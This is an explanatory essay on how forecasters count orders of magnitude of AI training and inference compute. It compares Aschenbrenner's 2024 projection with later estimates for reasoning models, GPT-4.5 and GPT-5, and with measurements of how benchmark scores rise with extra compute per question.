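# Counting orders of magnitude in AI progress after reasoning models and inference scaling

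## What does counting orders of magnitude mean, and what did the 2024 count predict?

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) count in OOMs because developers have multiplied the computation behind their largest models by thousands within a few years, and growth that large is easier to follow in tenfold steps. To count the OOMs, a forecaster works out how many separate an old model from a new one, estimates how many OOMs developers will add by some future year, and judges from the total how capable that year's models will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known count in June 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of his series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant that they could do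 the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.

### Operations, training stages and effective compute

The count starts with floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a computer multiplying or adding two numbers (Filan 2024, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*). Training compute is the total number of these operations used to make a model. Developers seldom publish that total, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the research organisation does this for its database of models. For a language model, the usual shortcut is 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. Where the size of the model or its data is unknown, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by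 their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, typically 30 to 50%. For instance, OpenAI's ImageGPT took 2,500 days of work on a chip capable of 125 trillion operations a second, which comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% utilisation.

Developers use compute at several stages of a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which developers feed a model enormous amounts of text or other data, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A language model learns to predict the next token at this stage. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then refine through post-training. In one form of post-training, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to whether it succeeds. Inference is the use of the finished model, and each answer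 requires additional compute. A reasoning model uses more compute per answer because it writes a chain of thought, or intermediate text, before its reply.

In mid-2024, the count covered almost only pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation from that spring, gave two reasons. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its compute, took pretraining compute as their input, and later fine-tuning used little compute by comparison.

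Better methods also count, because they let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 10 times as much compute as the old one, using a method that needs only a third of the compute for the same result. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows by a factor of 10 × 3 = 30. In OOMs, the growth is about 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, since a threefold gain is about half an order of magnitude and multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms. Large errors can look small in this notation, because overestimating the total by half an OOM makes the answer about three times too big.

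### The count from GPT-2 to the end of 2027

Aschenbrenner started with Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for three OpenAI models: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. Compute grew by roughly 2 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and by 1.5 to 2 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought the jump to GPT-3 was unusual because OpenAI could go from a small experiment to using an entire existing data centre, whereas GPT-4 required a new and much larger cluster. Over the previous 15 years, the compute used to train leading systems had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year, or slightly more than threefold. Under Moore's law, the old rule for how fast computer chips improve, growth was 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. Most of the difference came from higher spending, and some came from chips built specially for AI.

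Aschenbrenner also assumed 0.5 OOM a year for algorithmic efficiency. The best data came from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where researchers had cut the compute needed for a given performance at about that rate from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner counted only 1 to 2 OOMs of efficiency gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4, since GPT-3 was largely a scaled-up GPT-2 and OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022.

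| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs "very likely", 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (sum of the two) | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | base model to chatbot, no figure | chatbot to agent, no figure |

The forecast ranges from 3 OOMs (2 from compute and 1 from efficiency) to 6 (3 from each), with a best guess of 5. Two OOMs from each make only 4, so a total of 5 requires either the larger cluster that Aschenbrenner called plausible or a longer period. At 1 OOM a year, the four years he wrote of give 4 OOMs, while the nearly five years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 give 4.8. Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. He remarked that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of the same level in about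 a minute.

Aschenbrenner used an analogy to get from that count to an AI researcher. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, while granting that such comparisons are flawed. About five OOMs separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, and he projected about five more by the end of 2027, so he expected an equally large gain in ability, to models that could outperform people with doctorates. He cited the scaling laws, which by his reckoning had held over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute, and benchmark scores that also rose smoothly when plotted in a suitable way. This is decent evidence that more compute will keep improving models, but it does not establish what human level of ability the next five OOMs will produce. The 2027 claim depends on that judgement at least as much as on the arithmetic.

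He gave another reason to expect that AGI, if it comes soon, will come within the decade. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so he argued that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of calendar years. He expected developers to pass through more than ten OOMs in the 2020s. After that, each further OOM would take far longer, because clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion would have used up most of what companies can spend and chip designers would have finished specialising their chips for AI. Most of the probability therefore falls in the years when OOMs go by quickly.

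Aschenbrenner's list of things that could go wrong begins with data. Under the shortcut formula, more pretraining compute means more parameters, more tokens or both, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, has about 30 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, and repeating the same text helps only up to a point. Aschenbrenner guessed that laboratories would get around the shortage with artificially generated data or RL, but he said the uncertainty was large and saw a real chance that progress would stall.

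### The two trend lines

The compute half of the count makes a definite prediction, which a short formula can express. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth of 0.5 OOM a year from its release in March 2023 then gives

training compute = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 10^(0.5 × years since March 2023).

By mid-2025, 2.3 years on, the line has risen 1.15 OOMs, or 14-fold, to about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the end of 2027, after 4.8 years, it has risen 2.4 OOMs, or about 250-fold, to 5.3 × 10²⁷. Aschenbrenner expected 2 to 3 extra OOMs, which would mean 2.1 × 10²⁷ to 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the line falls within his range and closer to his cautious figure.

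The starting point is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. It cites GPT-4 in its documentation as an example of a speculative estimate, a category for which it allows an error of about 31 times in either direction. That is 1.5 OOMs, or three years of growth at the assumed rate. An error in the starting point would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Individual models also fall above and below the line. In early 2025, when the line stood at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimates were 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3 and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

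Data centers large enough for the 2027 value seem to be coming. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have room for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A single model on the line, at 250 times GPT-4, would occupy the whole site for about a month. A model three OOMs above GPT-4 would occupy it for more than four months, which is possible but a long time to commit a site that Microsoft also wants for experiments and customers.

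The efficiency half is much harder to check. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's views and not the organisation's, collects later estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Including their error bars, the estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The author's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, whereas Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOM is about 3 times a year. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the tenfold guess includes post-training, which Aschenbrenner counted separately as unhobbling. Even so, the interval is wide enough to change the count greatly, since 4.8 years at 2 times a year adds 1.4 OOMs and 4.8 years at 50 times a year adds more than 8.

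The post also notes that multiplying compute by efficiency assumes a better method saves the same factor at every size of model. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that save more compute as training runs grow. If so, the two 0.5s in the count, for compute and efficiency, are partly one trend, and slower growth in compute would also slow efficiency gains.

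### What the five OOMs leave out

"Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that bring out abilities a base model already has, often using a small fraction of the pretraining compute. His examples include training on human feedback, prompting a model to reason step by step, and giving it tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the GPT-4 base model succeeded at 5% of METR's agentic tasks, which require a model to act over many steps. The version OpenAI post-trained for release succeeded at 20%, and better post-training, tools and supporting software raised the same base model's success rate to nearly 40%.

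Such gains are hard to convert into OOMs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of these techniques, proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain: if a technique improves a benchmark score as much as five times the training compute would, its gain is 5. But according to the survey, a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make the technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Step-by-step reasoning, which Aschenbrenner valued at more than 10 times the compute on mathematics, may do little for simple factual questions. He conceded that unhobbling was hard to put on the same scale as the other two drivers, guessed that it was at least roughly as important as they were, and left it out of the total. The five OOMs therefore describe only base models. They don't include the change from chatbot to something like a remote colleague,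 on which the claim about AI researchers depends.

Within that column he singled out test-time compute, another name for inference compute. Models in 2024 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens. He translated longer chains of thought into human working time by treating a token as a word of inner monologue and assuming that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

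| Tokens spent on a problem | Equivalent human working time | Increase in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | (ChatGPT in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | +1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | +2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | +3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | +4 OOMs |

The times depend entirely on the rate of 100 tokens a minute, for which Aschenbrenner cited no measurement. The calculation also assumes that a model uses its thousandth token as effectively as its tenth. The table is better read as an illustration of what was missing than as a forecast. Aschenbrenner gave a rough conversion of these OOMs into pretraining OOMs, based on research on a board game, but also left it out of the total.

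He thought a model might need only a little more training to reach the lower rows. It had to learn to notice its own errors, make plans and search among possible solutions, and "perhaps a small amount of RL" would teach it these skills. He did not estimate how many FLOP this would take. Three months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to use long chains of thought.

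## What did reasoning models change in the count of training compute?

The 2024 count assumed that the best models would have the most training compute. That stopped being true between the releases of o1 in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Leading models improved a great deal in those eleven months, though most were trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute.

### From o1 to GPT-5

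With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9% of the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, and o1 solved 74%. GPT-4o was OpenAI's standard model at the time, and OpenAI probably built o1 from it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports similar gains in science and programming. According to OpenAI, o1 kept improving with more RL and with more time to think, and the limits on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those on pretraining.

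Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were built on. A 20% increase is 0.08 OOM, so o1 would barely change a count of physical compute. Its gain belongs under unhobbling, for which Aschenbrenner gave no figure.

Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o. It fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of ordinary models to their benchmark scores, read off the compute at which such a model would match o1, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Across several benchmarks, and in a similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ran from 1 to 100, with a central value near 10. In the Claude comparison, about half of the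 gain came from letting the model write more before it answered, and the rest came from the training itself.

OpenAI was also still scaling up pretraining. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, which *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes as OpenAI's largest model yet and a step forward in "scaling unsupervised learning", meaning pretraining. GPT-4.5 does not write a chain of thought before it replies. The announcement compares its scores with those of GPT-4o and of o3-mini, a small reasoning model run at its highest setting.

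| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

More pretraining helped on every row, but RL on a small model helped more on mathematics, science and bug-fixing. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under half of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Fortune also reported that OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in its technical paper, then deleted the line within hours. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet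 did better than GPT-4.5 in many areas.

How much compute GPT-4.5 took is uncertain, because OpenAI declined to give its size or training resources, as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) noted. Two of Epoch AI's estimates disagree. Its list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that it seems to have inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. Its study of OpenAI's compute spending instead starts from the hardware, with 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days in 2024. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 30% utilisation those ranges give

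- low: 40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- high: 100,000 × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The geometric mean of that range is about 2 × 10²⁶, ten times GPT-4's training compute. That would put GPT-4.5 almost exactly on the line of 0.5 OOM a year, while the figure from benchmark scores would put it 0.5 OOM below.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had increased training compute roughly 100-fold with each previous whole-numbered GPT, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

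### Why OpenAI trained the smaller model

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the choice to post-training having become a less expensive way to improve a model. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New RL methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million for about the same gain.

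Epoch AI illustrates the developer's savings at a fixed level of performance. With the old methods, a model of GPT-4.5's quality took about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Spending the same $2 million of post-training on reasoning reaches that quality with only $20 million of pretraining, which cuts the total by a factor of about nine, from $202 million to $22 million. The saving depends on the tenfold compute-equivalent gain, which Epoch AI calls a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. The dollar amounts are illustrative too, since Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's actual cost to be only slightly below the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4. If half of the tenfold gain comes from longer answers, the developer has moved some of the cost from training to use.

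These sums don't explain why OpenAI did not apply the new RL to GPT-4.5, or apply much more of it to a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks RL was hard to scale quickly. A developer has to collect or write training problems and run many experiments to find out which problems and settings work. These experiments take more time and compute with a larger model. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models had been ahead in coding and people had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI therefore thinks that OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could before the release.

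Lower running costs may also have mattered, though Epoch AI gives this reason less weight. OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) and served the small model, which is cheaper to run.

### GPT-5 against the line

Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5's training compute is reportedly about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits with its other estimates. GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is a plausible guide to the low end. Epoch AI also found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute.

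GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4, so the line from the 2024 count had by then risen 1.2 OOMs:

line in August 2025 = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(0.5 × 2.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

shortfall = log₁₀(3.3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 5 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.8 OOM

GPT-5 therefore had about 15% of the compute predicted by the line. This shortfall of 0.8 OOM is a little over a year and a half of growth at 0.5 OOM a year, and the line had passed GPT-5's level around December 2023. The shortfall would be 0.9 OOM if GPT-5 used as much compute as GPT-4o, and 0.7 OOM if it used three times as much as GPT-4. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If GPT-5 used 2.2 times as much compute as the median estimate, it would still be 0.5 OOM short.

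The largest training runs kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year (0.7 OOM), faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. xAI's Grok-3, at 22 times GPT-4's training compute, was above Aschenbrenner's trend line in February 2025. But the largest models were no longer clearly the best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite its very large pretraining run. Aschenbrenner drew one line because the largest model was usually also the best until 2023. By mid-2025, a forecaster had to choose which to follow.

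Despite GPT-5's shortfall in compute, Epoch AI found dramatic improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks changed between the two steps, but it shows that a forecast of GPT-5's ability based on compute alone would have been far too low.

### What counts as training compute

All of these figures are for the final training run, which produces the released model. Counting only that run was always a simplification, and reasoning models made it less accurate.

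Experiments are the largest omission from counts of final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. At the rental prices Epoch AI assumes, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the hardware ranges for GPT-4.5 imply that its final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $5 billion even at the top of the range. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5 did, although the final run took less.

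Developers also train models on the outputs of other models. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on data from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warns that the small RL stages of such models may therefore be a poor guide to the compute that o1 or o3 required. DeepSeek built R1 on its base model V3, after partly distilling V3 from an earlier version of R1 built on an older base model. OpenAI used data from smaller models to train GPT-4.5. Whether a model was trained with help from others matters enough commercially that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

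Epoch AI asks whether the training compute of a large model should also count towards a small model that learns from its output. The answer could determine whether GPT-5 was behind schedule. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to write training data for GPT-5, adding GPT-4.5's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to GPT-5's 5 × 10²⁵ would give 2.5 × 10²⁶ and shrink the shortfall from 0.8 OOM to 0.1. Counting all of GPT-4.5's compute would attribute too much to GPT-5, because GPT-4.5 had other uses, but counting none would attribute too little. There is no accepted rule for dividing the compute between the two models.

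Developers keep the RL stage mostly secret. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times the training compute of o1, without saying what the axis measured. Epoch AI infers that the axis showed only RL compute, because an early version of o1 appears with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solves about 25% of AIME problems, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining. For its spending estimates, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training took between 1% and 30% of the compute of OpenAI's base models. That range matters little in a count of total compute, since adding 30% is only 0.1 OOM, but it matters a great deal for estimating how much further RL can grow. Even with full disclosure, counts of reasoning compute could differ, because developers often fine-tune a model on examples of good reasoning before RL starts, and may or may not call that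 stage reasoning training.

Outsiders also lost one way to estimate training compute. When a model's training compute was undisclosed, Epoch AI had estimated it from the model's benchmark scores. A reasoning model scores higher partly because it computes for longer when someone uses it, so the usual relationship between scores and training compute no longer applies. Epoch AI's list therefore gives no number for o1, o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only a note that each probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

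### Did pretraining stall or pause?

After GPT-5's release, some researchers concluded that scaling had run out. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes François Fleuret of Meta, who saw a plateau, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, who spoke of "diminishing returns". GPT-5 is weak evidence for this, since OpenAI had not scaled up the model's compute. GPT-4.5 is better evidence, because OpenAI gave it perhaps ten times GPT-4's compute, sold it at a very high price, and announced within about six weeks that it would retire the model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the much smaller model often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

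There is also reason to expect returns to fall. Scaling laws describe how accurately a model predicts the next token, and that accuracy can keep improving while the model learns little that is useful from the additional text. Axios reported that developers had already used nearly all the public text on the internet.

OpenAI denied that returns had fallen. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen said that GPT-4.5 was the point at the "next order of magnitude" and that "we are seeing the same returns". He was speaking on the day of the model's launch, so he had an interest in promoting it. He also described the steps between GPT models as improvements in both compute and efficiency, so he may have meant a tenfold increase in effective compute, which would make the physical increase smaller than tenfold.

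The blogger tmychow ran an independent check in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. Meta had released eight Llama 3 language models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Since their training methods were presumably similar, differences in their scores should mostly reflect pretraining compute. tmychow extended the trend in scores against compute to ten times GPT-4's compute and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above it. But GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training than Llama 3, which could have raised its scores enough to hide a weaker return from pretraining.

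Epoch AI's two estimates slightly suggest the opposite. If it did infer the 6.4 × 10²⁵ figure from benchmark scores, then GPT-4.5 scored like a typical model trained with about a third of the compute that its hardware suggests, as would be expected if returns were falling. But the benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which covers most of the gap, and the hardware estimate is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Neither comparison can settle whether an OOM of pretraining improved models less in 2025 than in 2023.

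The case for a pause holds even if returns did not stay constant, as long as RL was the better use of money, which the comparison of $4 million with $400 million makes easy to believe. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a post that Transformer quotes that pretraining is "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Returns are log-linear when each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of performance. RL began from such a small base that its first tenfold increases were very cheap, and pretraining would become competitive again once further increases in RL became expensive.

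Chips were scarce as well. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. It would have tied up around half of the company's supply for three months, leaving the rest for users and experiments. He thought it was unrealistic to build a model 100 times larger every two years, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. He thought doing so every three years might be feasible, since capacity would have to grow about fivefold each year. Transformer's article draws heavily on Epoch AI's post and on You, so these sources are best treated as a single line of evidence.

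There were also reasons to expect labs to return to scaling up pretraining. RL has to cover each kind of task that customers want, and tmychow notes that training in one area can make a model worse in another. A larger base model may also need a shorter chain of thought to reach the same answer, which becomes valuable when millions of people use it. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

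On this evidence, a pause is the more likely reading. The price difference and the chip shortage would have led OpenAI to the same decision even if pretraining had worked as well as ever, so we can infer little about returns from the decision. GPT-4.5 also improved on GPT-4o on every benchmark in OpenAI's table, which makes a complete stall less likely. A moderate fall in returns remains quite possible, and it would be hard to detect without a public comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 after the same RL.

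If returns to pretraining fell, each future OOM of pretraining is worth less than Aschenbrenner assumed, however many data centres developers build. If pretraining only paused, the old trend can resume, but behind schedule. That trend reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in about July 2026, while You's forecast did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

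## How much does ten times more inference compute buy?

A count of training compute leaves out the compute a reasoning model uses while it answers. Epoch AI credited this inference compute with about half of the gain in its Claude comparison, so a forecaster also needs to know how much a benchmark score rises when a model gets ten times more compute per question. Published measurements range from zero to about 30 percentage points, depending on the model, the questions and how the developer uses the compute.

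### Ways to spend more compute on one question

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to generate a longer chain of thought. Each token requires another pass through the model, and a reasoning model can use the extra tokens to check its steps or to drop a failing approach and try another. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) calls this serial test-time compute. Developers who use Claude 3.7 Sonnet can set a "thinking budget" for each question, but the model generally stops before it reaches the limit. A chart that plots scores against budgets can therefore overstate the compute used to reach the highest scores.

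A developer can also run many attempts at a question in parallel and choose an answer by majority vote or with a second model that scores the attempts. Anthropic used a scoring model and the equivalent of 256 attempts per question to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 84.8% on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. With more attempts, the scoring model kept improving accuracy after majority voting had stopped doing so.

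The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains why selection matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being right, ten attempts have a 65% chance of including a right answer, and a hundred have almost a 100% chance. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. The system also has to recognise the right answer, for instance by running a program against tests. Majority voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If 10% of attempts give the right answer and 30% share the same wrong one, more votes make the wrong result more certain.

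OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs, chose 50 to submit and scored 213 points. OpenAI calculated that choosing 50 at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It needed no selection strategy in that case because the contest's tests showed which programs worked.

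Agents use compute in a third way, by acting, looking at the result and acting again. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started slightly ahead of its predecessor, and the gap widened as Anthropic allowed both models more steps. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program written for one puzzle. The paper calls this loop the defining theme of the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

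Commercial systems often combine these methods, and outsiders can't tell which ones a given model uses. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, found in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that accuracy rises and efficiency falls steeply as developers combine more of the methods. A tenfold increase in inference compute can therefore mean quite different things for different models.

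### Why the compute axis is logarithmic

Researchers plot scores against the logarithm of compute because equal gains tend to need equal multiplications. On such an axis, a straight line means

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the number of points that each OOM adds. If b is 30, going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 adds 30 points for 9,000 extra tokens, and the next 30 points take 90,000 more. A line like this would appear if the questions in a benchmark needed very different amounts of thought, some a few hundred tokens and others tens of thousands, so that each tenfold increase brought a similar number of new questions within reach.

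Accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the straight line must be the middle of an S-shaped curve. This makes percentage points in the middle of the scale hard to compare with those at the top. The odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, allow a fairer comparison. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, while going from 89% to 99% raises them from about 8 to 99.

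### The o1 chart and similar curves

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of its accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam, one against RL training compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that each axis covers almost exactly 2 OOMs. He read the inference chart as a rise from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per OOM, which is about twice as steep as the RL chart. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a factor of 16 over 2 OOMs, or 4 per OOM. The 80% is approximate, as OpenAI's published score for o1 at its maximum setting, with a single attempt, was 74%.

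Ord found almost the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME. Anthropic reports that the model's accuracy on mathematics rises logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models improve similarly on ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, while o4-mini, a smaller model, went from 21% to 42%.

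Those settings don't correspond to fixed amounts of compute, but the cost of the runs is a rough guide to how much they used. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 cost about 2.1 times as much per task at medium as at low, and o4-mini about 4.6 times as much. If the same ratios held on ARC-AGI-1, o3 gained about 38 points per OOM and o4-mini about 32, close to Ord's 30. These estimates are rough because ARC Prize rounded o4-mini's low-setting cost to five cents and o3 returned only 93 of the 100 answers at medium.

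Ord says it is fairly common for scores to climb from 20% to 80% as inference compute increases 100x, especially on benchmarks that depend on reasoning. He adds that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or rise at a different, often worse, slope.

### Where the curves flatten

Extra attempts have helped much less than longer thinking. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a test of o3-preview, an early version of o3, with 6 and then 1,024 attempts per puzzle. Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so practically all of the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The table compares this test with OpenAI's results for o1.

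| Model and benchmark | Change in inference | Score | Points per OOM | Odds multiplied per OOM by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME | about 100x more thinking | 20% to 80% | 30 | 4 |
| o1, AIME | majority vote of 64 attempts | 74% to 83% | 5 | 1.3 |
| o1, AIME | scoring function picks from 1,000 attempts | 74% to 93% | 6 | 1.6 |
| o1, GPQA Diamond | majority vote of 64 attempts | 77.3% to 78.0% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
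| o3-preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 6 attempts to 1,024 (172x compute) | 75.7% to 87.5% | 5 | 1.4 |

Part of the difference comes from the starting point. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum setting before adding votes, so only the hardest questions remained. The small samples also make the figures noisy: a single AIME paper has 15 questions, and ARC Prize used 100 puzzles. But these factors don't easily explain the GPQA row, where o1 still got 23% of the questions wrong and 64 times more compute corrected almost none of them. Voting presumably didn't help because o1's most common answer to most of those questions was wrong.

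Lengthening the chain of thought also stops helping at some point. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 1.9% at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium. At high effort it often timed out on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and where ARC Prize could compare high and medium on the same puzzle, high consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer. Answers that took longer were also wrong more often, which suggests that the model spends its longest chains on puzzles it can't solve. A few weeks later ARC Prize got complete results at high effort, and o3 scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1. The more expensive o3-pro scored 59.3%.

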